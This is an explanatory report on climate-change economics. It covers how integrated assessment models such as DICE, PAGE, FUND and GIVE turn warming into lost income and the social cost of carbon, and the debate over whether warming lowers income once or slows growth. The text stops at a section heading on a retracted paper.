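# Climate Change as Catastrophe or Gradual Loss: How Deaths and Lasting Damage Are Weighed Against Economic Growth

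## What is being weighed against what?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting changes in weather, oceans and ice. People cause it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide that traps heat. Economists ask how much harm the warming does, what prevention would cost, and how much prevention is worth paying for. The field took its modern form in 1992, when the American economist William Nordhaus built the first model to combine the climate and the economy. Epidemiologists and moral philosophers work on the same questions, because much of the harm consists of deaths and much of it falls on people not yet born.

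If income per person grows by 1.5 percent a year for 75 years, it reaches about 3.05 times today's level, because each year's growth builds on the last. If warming then takes away 10 percent, people in 2100 are still about 2.75 times as rich as people now, even though the same warming may kill millions.

Both statements can be true, because deaths have little effect on average income. The population projection behind most current climate scenarios puts the world population at 9.9 billion in 2100, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). If, purely for illustration, extra heat killed two million of them every year, that would be about one person in 5,000. Total production and the number of people sharing it would both shrink slightly, and if the dead were poorer than average, income per survivor would rise.

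Neither statement is enough to decide what to do. The first compares 2100 with today, but a government choosing a policy has to compare 2100 with and without that policy. The lost tenth is large on that comparison, because a tenth of a tripled income is about 30 percent of what people earn now, every year. The second statement gives a death toll, but not how many deaths a particular policy would prevent, or how many the same money would prevent if spent on clinics and clean water.

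### Three kinds of harm

One kind of damage is the deaths that warming causes directly. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025), a review of the economic literature, cites research in which each extra day above 32°C raises the death rate by about 0.1 percent in the United States and by about six times as much in developing countries.

Lasting degradation is a loss of income, health or environment that persists for generations among those who survive. Maize yields, for example, change little until temperatures reach 25 to 30°C, but in the studies that Bilal and Stock review, every additional day above 35°C cuts them by 2 percent. A farming region that gets more such days each decade has poorer harvests with each generation, even if nobody there starves.

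A catastrophe is an outcome in which a large share of people die or lose most of their consumption, up to the collapse of societies or human extinction. One example would be harvests failing on several continents in the same years, followed by famine and war. Nobody has observed such an event, so its probability can't be estimated directly from past data. But climate scientists can identify physical changes that might start or worsen one. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in Desdemona Despair's copy of the *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warns that each fraction of a degree and each year above 1.5°C of warming raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, ocean circulation and permafrost, the frozen ground that releases carbon as it thaws. Such a change need not be a catastrophe, since an ice sheet, for example, can take centuries to melt, which gives people time to leave the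 coast.

Deaths and lasting damage can each come slowly or all at once. Slightly hotter summers add a few deaths to many ordinary weeks, while a single heatwave can kill thousands in days. Harvests can shrink by a fraction of a percent a year, or a flood can ruin a farm in an afternoon. In 2022 floods covered a third of Pakistan, though Bilal and Stock caution that no single event like this can be attributed to climate change alone. Slow changes can do more harm than sudden ones, since a few extra deaths a week across thousands of cities add up to more than most disasters cause. Slow harm is also easier to estimate, because researchers have decades of small variations in weather to learn from.

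### How warm the world is, and how warm it may become

Scientists measure global warming as the rise in average surface temperature above the 1850–1900 level, which they use to approximate the pre-industrial climate. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster and colleagues (2026) estimate that human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, it would pass 1.5°C around 2030. Individual years can be hotter or cooler than this trend. The European Union's climate monitor, Copernicus, considers it virtually certain that 2026 will end above 1.5°C, as 2024 did, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). This is partly because of an exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural and temporary warming of the tropical Pacific.

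In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, measured as an average over decades. UNEP now believes there is no chance of staying below 1.5°C. It expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

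Researchers study the effects of such warming using scenarios, which are consistent stories about population, technology and policy, each with the emissions that would follow. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set, which climate modellers around the world will share. Hausfather ran its seven scenarios through a simple climate model and got between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming in 2100. The "medium" scenario, which freezes climate policies as they stood in 2025, gives 2.9°C, with a range from 2.2°C to 3.9°C because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. It also gives a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. The top scenario of the previous set reached 4.7°C in the same model, but Van Vuuren and colleagues now call its emissions implausible, given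 the falling cost of renewable energy and the spread of climate policy. They attach no probabilities to the new scenarios, so the medium scenario is not a forecast.

The scenarios' economic assumptions changed in 2024, and income per person in 2100 is now 10 to 25 percent lower in most of them than in the older versions. This routine revision of growth and population projections changed future income by at least as much as the climate loss in the opening example. The assumed growth rate has an even larger effect. At 1 percent a year, income in 75 years is 2.1 times today's, and at 2 percent it is 4.4 times. Van Vuuren and colleagues also build every scenario on the assumption that climate change has no impact on the economy, and leave other researchers to work out the impacts afterwards. The wealth in 2100 is therefore an input to the scenarios and not evidence that a warmer world will be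 rich.

### Income, costs and benefits

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP per person is the usual measure of average income. Bilal and Stock list deaths, violent crime, civil unrest and migration among the effects of warming that directly affect people's lives but do not appear directly in GDP. GDP can even rise after a disaster, because rebuilding a house adds to output while the loss of the old house is not subtracted. For this reason, economists usually judge living standards by consumption, the goods and services that a person uses in a year. Consumption better reflects how people live, but it also leaves out deaths.

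Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and losses in money. When something has no market price, analysts infer one. For example, they infer a price for the risk of death from what people give up to reduce it slightly. In the standard form, a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation, so a policy can pass while leaving many people worse off.

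The social cost of carbon expresses the harm from emissions in the same unit as the cost of cutting them, so that climate policy can compare the two. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) defines it as the discounted value of the change in consumption caused by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide. A modeller can calculate it by running the same model twice, with slightly more carbon dioxide the second time, and comparing consumption in every later year. The modeller discounts each future loss, reducing it by a percentage for each year until it occurs, before adding it to the total.

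Under the usual rule, a policy should go ahead only if it cuts emissions for less than the social cost of carbon per tonne. If the social cost were $100, a wind farm that avoids emissions at $40 a tonne would pass and a scheme at $150 a tonne would fail. If the modeller leaves a harm out of the social cost, it doesn't count in the decision either. Bilal and Stock state the rule for projects too small to change the general course of the economy and the climate, and it fits badly with a harm that might change both.

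### What a lost dollar means to the rich and to the poor

Adding up dollars treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody. Most economists think an extra dollar does more for a poor person, and they usually express this with a welfare function:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here c is a person's consumption and u is the welfare they get from it. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, instead. For every η, the value of one more dollar is c^(−η).

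The parameter η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption, c, rises. Suppose one person consumes $2,000 a year and another consumes $60,000. At η = 1 a dollar is worth 1/c, so a dollar lost by the poorer person counts 30 times as much as one lost by the richer person. At η = 2 it is worth 1/c², and the poorer person's dollar counts 900 times as much. If each loses a tenth of their consumption, the two losses count equally at η = 1, and the poorer person's counts 30 times as much at η = 2.

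| Weight of the poorer person's loss, relative to the richer person's | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses one dollar | 1 | 30 | 900 |
| Each loses a tenth of consumption | 1/30 | 1 | 30 |

A higher η can either lower or raise estimates of the harm from climate change. If people in 2100 are three times as rich as people now, a dollar they lose counts a third as much as a dollar today at η = 1, and a ninth as much at η = 2. A high η therefore makes harm to a richer future look small beside the cost of cutting emissions now. But within any one year, a high η also gives more weight to losses in poor countries, which warming tends to hit harder. For example, Sweden will probably gain farm output from some warming, while Mali will presumably lose it. Bilal and Stock find that taking such inequality into account tends to double the social cost of carbon.

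How a loss is spread also matters. Among equally rich people, an average loss of 10 percent could mean that everyone loses a tenth, or that one person in five loses half. GDP is the same in both cases. At η = 1, the concentrated loss reduces total welfare about 1.3 times as much as the evenly spread one, and at η = 2, 1.8 times as much.

The formula gives the welfare of a living person at some level of consumption, so using it to measure how bad a death is requires a further assumption about the value of being alive. When η is 1 or more, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a small chance of near-total ruin can outweigh everything else in the sum.

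### Where people disagree

Many economists see climate change as a real but manageable cost to a growing world economy. In Nordhaus's 1992 model, each degree of warming lowered productivity by less than 1 percent, and the best policy let warming exceed 3°C by 2100 while taxing carbon at a slowly rising rate. People who take this view acknowledge the deaths but argue that poverty kills as well, that growth pays for hospitals, cooling and sea walls, and that very fast emission cuts use money that could do good elsewhere. Their case is strongest if damages stay within the range of past experience and if growth reaches the people most exposed to heat. Estimates of the damage, including Nordhaus's own, have risen since 1992.

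Others expect severe and lasting losses, some on the evidence and some on moral grounds. Adrien Bilal, co-author of the review, and Diego Känzig estimate that each degree of warming eventually lowers world output by 22 percent. Their figure is high because they track the effects of global temperature, including storms and ocean heat, while most studies track local temperature. Bilal and Stock estimate from the wider literature that the loss is 2 to 3 percent per degree. The British economist Nicholas Stern reached a high cost in his 2006 review by counting the welfare of future generations almost as fully as that of people alive today. Even the 22 percent figure does not make the future poorer than the present on average. Another 1.5°C of warming would take about a third of income, but if income triples, that still leaves twice today's level. This camp objects to leaving every later generation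 far poorer than it need be, with the heaviest losses where people have least.

Others, most famously the late American economist Martin Weitzman, base the decision on the worst case. Bilal and Stock also treat deep uncertainty about a climate that human civilisation has never experienced as a central reason for concern, and they add that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to quantify it. In Hausfather's runs, warming in the highest new scenario has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 4.4°C by 2100, and no one has data on how societies fare at such temperatures. People in this camp would cut emissions for the same reason that households buy fire insurance, without waiting for a reliable estimate of the average loss. Their critics reply that if a small, unmeasured chance of disaster can justify any expense, it would also justify unlimited spending against every other imaginable disaster.

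## How do economic models turn warming into lost income?

Economists put a price on warming with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, emissions, temperature and damages in one calculation. The best known is Nordhaus's 1992 Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), which he built at Yale University. According to VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, his papers of 1975 and 1977 were the first to put carbon dioxide and the climate into a model of long-run economic growth. *Economics Nobel goes to inventor of models used in UN 1.5C report* (Climate Home News, 2018) credits him with proposing 2°C as an upper limit for warming in the 1970s. Those early models looked for the cheapest way to hold down emissions and did not estimate the harm from warming. In Nordhaus's own account, quoted in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus* (Yohe, 2026), he discarded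 the first model, tried several others, including one that had a damage function but did not model change over time, and finally arrived at DICE.

Nordhaus shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026, aged 85. In Resources for the Future's *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins* (2026), Stavins, a Harvard economist, attributes much of DICE's influence to Nordhaus publishing its code from the start, which was very unusual at the time. Anyone could change an assumption and rerun the model, and many of his critics did. The Obama and Biden administrations used DICE in making climate policy.

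### Inside DICE

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes one kind of good, and it moves forward in steps of five years. Even the length of the step matters. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that the ten-year steps of older versions raised the best carbon tax by up to half, compared with yearly steps. Each step begins with output, the total that people produce:

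Y = A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, which determines how much people can make from a given amount of both. The exponent γ sets how strongly output responds to extra capital. Modellers fix the paths of population and productivity in advance, so warming can slow growth in DICE only by leaving people less to invest.

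The model then calculates emissions as output times the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output, minus the share that policy prevents, plus emissions from land use. In the 2023 version, which Barrage and Nordhaus describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, carbon dioxide per dollar falls by 1.5 percent a year at first, even without new policy. If output grew by 3 percent a year, industrial emissions would still grow by about 1.5 percent a year.

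Oceans, soils and plants absorb some of these emissions, but their share shrinks as the total grows. In a comparison of detailed carbon models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Older versions of DICE did not capture this effect. DICE then converts the carbon in the air into warming. In the current version, each doubling of the concentration eventually adds 3°C, though the oceans delay this warming because they heat up slowly.

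Finally, DICE subtracts two costs from output:

Q = (1 − Λ) · (1 − Ω) · Y

Here Ω is the share of output lost to warming and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. If warming takes 3 percent and cutting emissions takes 1 percent, people have about 96 percent of Y left.

*Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (Glanemann, Willner and Levermann, 2020) describes the problem as how to divide income between consumption, investment and mitigation. Consumption raises welfare now, while investment raises output later, and emissions with it. Mitigation reduces damage decades later, because temperature responds slowly. A computer searches for the path with the highest total welfare, counting everybody in every period but giving later periods less weight. On the best path, the last tonne of emissions that people avoid costs as much to prevent as the harm it would have caused, so the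 best carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon.

The cost of mitigation strongly affects that path. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that cutting emissions to zero would have cost 11 percent of world output in 2020 but would cost only 2.7 percent in 2100, as clean technology gets cheaper and economies use less carbon. These falling costs favor a slow start, and the best path prevents 39 percent of emissions in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100.

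### The damage function

All the harm in DICE comes from one formula, the damage function:

Ω = ψ · T²

T is the rise in temperature since pre-industrial times, and ψ (psi) is a number that sets the size of the loss. Because the formula squares T, doubling the warming quadruples the loss. In the first version of DICE, 3°C of warming reduced world output by 1.33 percent. In the 2023 version, 3°C reduces it by 3.1 percent, which corresponds to a ψ of about 0.0035, and 4.5°C reduces it by 7.0 percent.

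Barrage and Nordhaus build the 3.1 percent from three parts. A survey of published studies gives 1.6 percent, and a separate study of tipping points adds 1 percent. The remaining 0.5 percent, about a sixth of the total, is their own judgement about harms that the studies leave out or that nobody has measured reliably. These harms include biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, which the surveyed studies generally omit.

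In this formula, the share of output lost depends only on how warm the world is. A rise of 3°C therefore causes the same percentage loss whether it takes fifty years or two hundred, and however rich people become.

With this function, the best policy lets warming reach 2.6°C in 2100 and requires a worldwide carbon price of $115 a tonne in 2050. The social cost of carbon on that path is $59 for a tonne emitted in 2025.

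| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Output lost in 2100 | Carbon price in 2050 | Gain over current policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.6°C | 4.4% | about $12 | none |
| Paris pledges, extended to 2100 | about 3°C | 3.1% | $63 | $85 trillion |
| Best trade-off | 2.6°C | 2.3% | $115 | $120 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 1.4% | $200 | $107 trillion |

A policy's gain is the extra consumption it gives everyone from now on, discounted to the present. The best policy beats the 2°C limit by about $12 trillion, or about 0.2 percent of total consumption. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about damages. When Barrage and Nordhaus tried a damage function in which 3°C costs 9 percent of output, from a literature survey by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, the 2°C limit passed the cost-benefit test, and the social cost of carbon in 2020 rose from $50 to $124. Glanemann,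 Willner and Levermann put a different damage function into an older version of DICE and also found that the best level of warming was around 2°C.

Two of the model's assumptions probably make the gains in the table too large. It projects 3.6°C of warming under current policies, well above the 2.8°C that the UN Environment Programme now expects, and less warming would leave less damage for a better policy to prevent. It also applies the same carbon price in every country, which makes cutting emissions look cheaper than it will be.

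### What one tonne costs in a year

The same function gives the yearly damage from a single tonne of carbon dioxide. Agarwala and Tol (2026) note in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* that warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

Suppose that the world is already 2°C warmer, that it produces $120 trillion a year, and that damage is 0.0035 · T² of output. The harm from slightly more warming depends on the slope of the curve at that point, which is 2 × 0.0035 × T, or 0.014 at 2°C. The extra damage is then:

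0.014 × $120 trillion × 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ $0.75 a year

The tonne causes this damage year after year, because the warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. The yearly amount depends on the temperature and the size of the world economy. At 3°C of warming it would be about $1.13, or about $2.27 if world output had doubled by then.

The result is proportional to ψ. With the damage function of the first DICE, the tonne would cost about 32 cents a year at 2°C. With Howard and Sterner's 9 percent loss at 3°C, it would cost about $2.16. The two estimates therefore differ nearly sevenfold before anyone chooses a discount rate.

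### PAGE, FUND and GIVE

For years the US government used two other models alongside DICE, whose estimates fell between theirs. Chris Hope of Cambridge University built PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), which Nicholas Stern used for his 2006 review. PAGE runs thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. One input is the power to which it raises temperature, so damage rises faster with warming in some runs than in others. The model also includes a chance of a sudden large loss once warming passes an uncertain threshold. Its output is a range of possible costs, and a few very bad runs can raise the average considerably.

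Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, began FUND (the Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution), which has separate formulas for agriculture, forests, water, heating, cooling, storms, sea level, biodiversity and several diseases. In FUND, poor countries are more vulnerable but become less so as they grow richer. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, split the model into 198 countries and got a social cost of carbon of only $8.40 a tonne in their main case. That case discounts future welfare at a steep 3 percent a year, and the figure rises to $33.50 if the rate is cut to 1 percent. Some countries gain, India because extra carbon dioxide helps its crops grow and northern Europe because it saves on heating.

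The shape of the damage curve matters as well as its height. Hwang and Tol fitted several well-known damage functions to the same published estimates and kept everything else the same. A squared function, like that in DICE, gave $9.00 a tonne, a straight line gave $13.10, and two straight lines with a bend between them gave $18.00. An exponential function gave only $1.10, even though it climbs fastest at high temperatures. To fit the estimates, a curve that steep has to be nearly flat at moderate warming, so most of the harm it projects comes late, when discounting has made it small.

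Tol has therefore stopped relying on any one shape. Agarwala and Tol fit nine functions to a newer collection of estimates and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. They also assume that vulnerability falls with income, so that a country three times as rich loses about a third less of its income at the same warming. They estimate a social cost of carbon of $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and attribute the low figure mainly to this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for harms like malaria, which clinics can prevent, but harder to defend for damage to coral reefs or coastal property.

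The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE) was a response to a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which found that the older models had fallen behind the science. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built it from recent studies of four sectors. GIVE estimates the cost of emissions but doesn't search for the best policy. The team ran it 10,000 times over a wide range of projections for population, income, emissions and climate, and got an average cost of $185 per tonne of CO2.

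| Sector in GIVE | Average cost per tonne | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from temperature | $90 | $39 to $165 |
| Agriculture | $84 | −$23 to $263 |
| Energy for buildings | $9 | $4 to $15 |
| Sea-level rise | $2 | $0 to $4 |
| Total | $185 | $44 to $413 |

Almost half of this is the money value that GIVE puts on deaths. For agriculture, the model starts with the effect of heat, rain and carbon dioxide on harvests and uses a model of world trade to work out how prices and farmers respond. The range for agriculture includes a gain, because carbon dioxide might help crops more than heat hurts them. Energy costs are small because people spend more on cooling but less on heating. For sea-level rise, GIVE divides the world's coasts into over 12,000 segments and assumes that each will protect itself, retreat or stay put, whichever is cheapest. Governments often build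 too late or in the wrong place, so the true cost is likely to be higher than GIVE's estimate.

Rennert and colleagues also broke down the difference between their estimate of $185 and the $44 from an older version of DICE. New climate and economic projections, with a discount rate of 3 percent, raised the figure to $59, and the new damage functions raised it to $80. Cutting the discount rate to 2 percent accounted for the rest, about three-quarters of the total increase. Someone who prefers the older 3 percent rate can therefore accept all of GIVE's evidence on damage and still arrive at less than half its total.

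### Oceans, labour and air

Rennert and colleagues list harms that GIVE leaves out, including biodiversity loss, conflict, migration and lost labour productivity. In 2026, Bernie Bastien-Olvera of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and his colleagues filled in some of the gaps by adding ocean damage to a regional model related to DICE, the science magazine Eos reported in February. Counting harm to fisheries, fish farming, corals, mangroves and seaports raised the social cost of carbon from about $51 to $97 a tonne.

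A major difficulty is deciding how easily people can replace what the sea provides. A sea wall can partly replace a reef that protects a beach, so the wall's cost gives a rough value for that protection. But nothing replaces the pleasure of knowing that the reef exists. James Rising, an economist at the University of Delaware who was not part of the team, found the work convincing overall but told Eos that it treats such intangible values in a simple way. Bastien-Olvera considers the total conservative because it leaves out kelp forests and seagrass, among other things.

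Heat also slows people down at work. A University of California, Davis study estimates this loss at $41 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 (described in Kerlin, *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity*, 2026). Models still don't put a price on air pollution. *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) identifies wildfire smoke and ground-level ozone as the effects modellers should add first, because the evidence for them is strong enough to use.

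The $46 and $41 estimates can't be added to GIVE's $185, because each figure depends on the model that produced it. The ocean study started from $51 a tonne for damage on land, compared with GIVE's $185, so the two clearly differ in more than their treatment of the sea. GIVE's total falls to $80 with a 3 percent discount rate, and an ocean estimate would also change if someone recalculated it in another model.

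Some of the harms may also overlap. Heat that slows farm workers also reduces the harvest, which GIVE already counts in part. Ozone forms faster on hot days, so studies of heat deaths may include some deaths from ozone. DICE includes a 0.5 percent allowance for missing harms, so anyone who adds one of those harms should reduce the allowance. In other cases the harms make each other worse. For example, a country that loses its fisheries has to buy more grain and then suffers more when grain harvests fail. A proper total would require putting all of these harms into one model with one set of assumptions. Rennert and colleagues expect that this would raise their estimate, although adaptation might offset part of the increase.

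### Was the damage function guesswork?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that modellers had made up their damage functions. Physicists have a sound theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but he said economists have no comparable theory showing that losses rise with the square of temperature, and no data on what happens at very high temperatures. A modeller who can freely choose the damage function and discount rate can get almost any social cost of carbon, and the equations make the result look more precise than it is.

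The Australian economist Steve Keen criticizes the numbers behind the early function. In 1991 Nordhaus assumed that climate change would hardly affect 87 percent of the American economy, largely because that work takes place indoors or away from the weather. Keen objects that this confuses climate with weather. An office still needs electricity, working roads and food for its staff, and heat and storms can interrupt all of them. Nordhaus knew that such estimates were very uncertain. When he asked 19 experts in 1994 what 3°C of warming by 2090 would cost, their answers ranged from no loss to 21 percent of world output.

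Barrage and Nordhaus defend small models as a clear way to think about trade-offs between present and future, but do not claim that DICE reproduces the real economy. Others point out that a government without a damage function still has to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and that its decision implies some figure for the damage. With a model, critics can at least see that figure and change it.

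The defenders' best evidence is that the damage function no longer rests on one person's estimate. When Rennert and colleagues replaced their four sectors with two global damage functions from literature surveys, the average cost changed by between −18 and +11 percent. This is a useful check because a sum of separate sectors could easily have come out several times higher or lower. The check is not fully independent, though, because both methods leave out many of the same harms, such as biodiversity loss.

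Pindyck's criticism therefore fits the early versions of DICE better than the current ones, at least for warming of up to about 3°C. Even in that range, estimates from respectable surveys of the evidence differ by a factor of three. Above 4°C, his criticism still holds. The DICE formula gives a loss of about an eighth of world output at 6°C, and Barrage and Nordhaus themselves warn that the function is not well suited to such temperatures.

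## Does warming lower income once or slow growth for good?

In the DICE model, the share of output lost to warming depends only on the temperature. If the temperature stopped rising, the economy would return to roughly its usual growth rate, but from a lower starting point. Economists call such a one-time drop in income a level effect. A growth effect is a slowdown in growth itself, and its losses compound because each year of slower growth leaves a smaller economy for the next year to build on.

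A one-time loss of income and a lasting cut in growth are hard to tell apart at first. If warming lowers income once by 1 percent, the loss is still 1 percent after 75 years. If it instead cuts annual growth from 1.5 to 1.4 percent, the loss is about 1 percent after ten years, 7 percent after 75 years and nearly 14 percent after 150.

A level effect can also last for generations, because the warming from carbon dioxide does. It slows growth while the temperature is rising. If each degree lowers income by 3 percent and the world goes on warming by 0.27°C per decade, growth will be about 0.08 percentage points a year slower until the warming stops. After that, the loss stays at a fixed percentage of what income would have been. With a growth effect, the percentage loss would keep increasing even at a constant temperature.

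### How economists learn from hot years

Hot countries tend to be poor. *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012) reports that national income is 8.5 percent lower for each extra degree of average temperature. But hot and cold countries also differ in their institutions and history, and many economists think those differences explain the gap. The paper therefore compares each country with itself, using weather and output data for 125 countries from 1950 to 2003 to check whether a country grew more slowly in its hotter years.

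Dell and colleagues ran a panel regression, which uses a dataset that follows many countries over many years. The regression gives each country its own constant, the country effect, which absorbs everything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past. It also gives each year its own constant, the year effect, which absorbs whatever hit all countries at once, such as a jump in the oil price. They used separate year effects for each region of the world and for poor countries. What remains is how unusually hot a country was in a given year and how unusually slowly it grew.

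Suppose a country normally grows by 4 percent a year, but in one year growth everywhere is a percentage point below normal, so the country should grow by 3 percent. If that year is 1°C hotter than expected and the country grows by only 2 percent, the observation suggests a loss of one percentage point of growth per degree. The regression averages nearly 5,000 such observations, so the effects of wars, elections and good luck should mostly cancel out. A country's economic growth doesn't determine its weather from one year to the next, so hot years come close to a natural experiment.

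To separate level effects from growth effects, Dell and colleagues looked at what happens after the heat has passed. In their model, growth in a given year is:

growth = g + (β + γ) · T(this year) − β · T(last year)

Here g is the country's normal growth rate, T is temperature, β is the level effect and γ is the growth effect. Heat that spoils a harvest lowers output this year, but next year's harvest is normal, so growth rebounds by the same amount. If heat stops a firm from investing in better machines, the firm loses a year of progress and never makes it up.

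| Growth rate | Normal year | Hot year | Year after | Later years | Income lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect only | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% | none |
| Growth effect only | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | about 1% |

Adding the effects of this year's and last year's temperature on growth cancels β, the effect on the level of income, and leaves γ, the effect on its growth rate. If the sum is zero, the heat affected only the level of income. The same method works with five or ten years of past temperatures, which allows for delayed effects.

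In the poorer half of countries, growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower in a year that was 1°C hotter. Dell and colleagues found no reliable effect in the richer half. When they included the previous year's temperature, poor countries lost 1.6 points in the hot year and regained an uncertain 0.5 points in the next, so about 1.1 points of the loss remained. The remaining loss was similar when they included five or ten years of past temperatures, but they couldn't distinguish it from zero in one version with ten years of both temperature and rainfall. They called the evidence for a growth effect suggestive. They also found that hot years reduced industrial output in poor countries and made irregular changes of leader more likely, which could plausibly hold back growth for longer than a bad harvest does.

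The difference is large for poor countries. Suppose one of them warms steadily by 2°C over 75 years, so that its average warming over the period is 1°C. If each degree lowers annual growth by 1.3 percentage points, the country ends up about 60 percent poorer than it would have been. If each degree only lowers the level of income by 1.3 percent, it ends up 2.6 percent poorer.

### A 23 percent loss and 800 other models

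Dell and colleagues fitted a straight line for poor countries and another for rich ones. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, fitted a single curve to 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that productivity peaks at an annual average of 13°C and falls on either side. A warm year therefore helps cold countries and hurts hot ones, and the damage per degree increases with the heat. Only about a tenth of the world's people live in places cooler than the peak. They then combined the curve with climate projections, let the losses compound, and estimated that unmitigated warming would make average world income 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. They cautioned that the data made it difficult to tell whether warming slows growth or lowers income once.

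No economic theory determines the shape of the curve relating temperature to GDP, how to adjust for each country's long-run trend, or how many past years to include. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) tested 800 combinations of such choices. It scored each model by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest.

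Many models did equally well, including some that left out temperature. Among the best-scoring models with growth effects, the 95 percent range for world output in 2100 ran from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain. Among those with level effects, it ran from an 8.5 percent loss to a 1.8 percent gain, centred on a loss of 1 to 2 percent. The preferred model of Burke and colleagues was not among the best in any of the tests.

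The growth models' range is so wide that it includes warming making the world four and a half times richer, which nobody expects. It is wide because errors compound, and an error of one percentage point in annual growth more than doubles or halves projected income over 80 years. Errors in the level models don't compound this way, so their narrow range is not evidence that they are right. The rebound after hot years is a better argument for them. Newell and colleagues read it as a sign that most of the loss is temporary, while Dell and colleagues stressed the part that remained. Newell and colleagues also found that heat lowers the level of output in poor countries, with reasonable confidence above an annual average of 18°C.

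### Why hot countries do not fall behind forever

Income differences between countries offer a separate test. If each extra degree cut a poor country's growth by 1.3 percentage points every year, a country 1°C hotter than its neighbour would fall 8.5 percent behind within seven years. Hot countries have been hot throughout history, yet they are only 8.5 percent poorer per degree. Either something must keep pulling their incomes back toward those of cooler countries, or they must have adapted to the heat.

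Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, identify that force as the spread of technology. In their model, a country builds partly on its own earlier technology and partly on that of the leading countries:

Q(this year) ∝ μ · Q(last year)^(1−ω) · F(last year)^ω

Q is the country's technology, F is the technology of the leading countries, and μ is how good the country is at adopting and inventing technology. The exponent ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the country draws on the leaders. Suppose heat permanently lowers μ by 1 percent. If ω is 0, the country gains nothing from the leaders, and its technology falls another 1 percent every year without end. If ω is 0.1, it loses 1 percent in the first year and 0.9 percent in the second, and the total loss levels off at 10 percent because the country gains more by copying the leaders as it falls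 further behind.

Nath and colleagues offer evidence that ω is above zero. Countries keep their rank in income for decades, but a country that grows unusually fast or slowly rarely does so for long. Countries at the technological frontier grow at similar rates regardless of how many patents they file. Productivity growth in rich countries explains a modest part of later growth elsewhere.

They then estimated the effects of temperature from data for 1960 to 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected extra degree lowers GDP by about 1 percent that year, and GDP is slightly lower still five years later. This is partly because the heat persists, with about 40 percent of the extra warmth remaining after one year and 20 percent after five. A researcher who ignores this could mistake the effect of continuing heat for permanent damage from the initial heat, so Nath and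 colleagues divided the total loss of income over ten years by the total extra warmth.

| What warming does | World output lost by 2099 | Loss in sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the same year's output | 2–3% | 5% |
| Slows growth for years, then stops | 8–13% | 21% |
| Slows growth permanently | 20–30% | 88% |

The middle row is Nath and colleagues' own projection, for 3.7°C of warming. The bottom row also implies that warming would nearly double income in Europe, where they estimate a gain of 0.6 percent. Such results are a good reason to doubt that warming permanently changes growth in single countries. But their model only keeps countries' incomes from drifting apart. If warming slowed invention in the leading countries, growth would slow everywhere, and they have no direct evidence on whether warming does this. They include a rough allowance for it, which adds almost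 one percentage point to the loss by 2099. Their estimates also leave out hurricanes, coastal flooding and tipping points, and for the hottest countries they extrapolate to temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

### The retracted Nature paper

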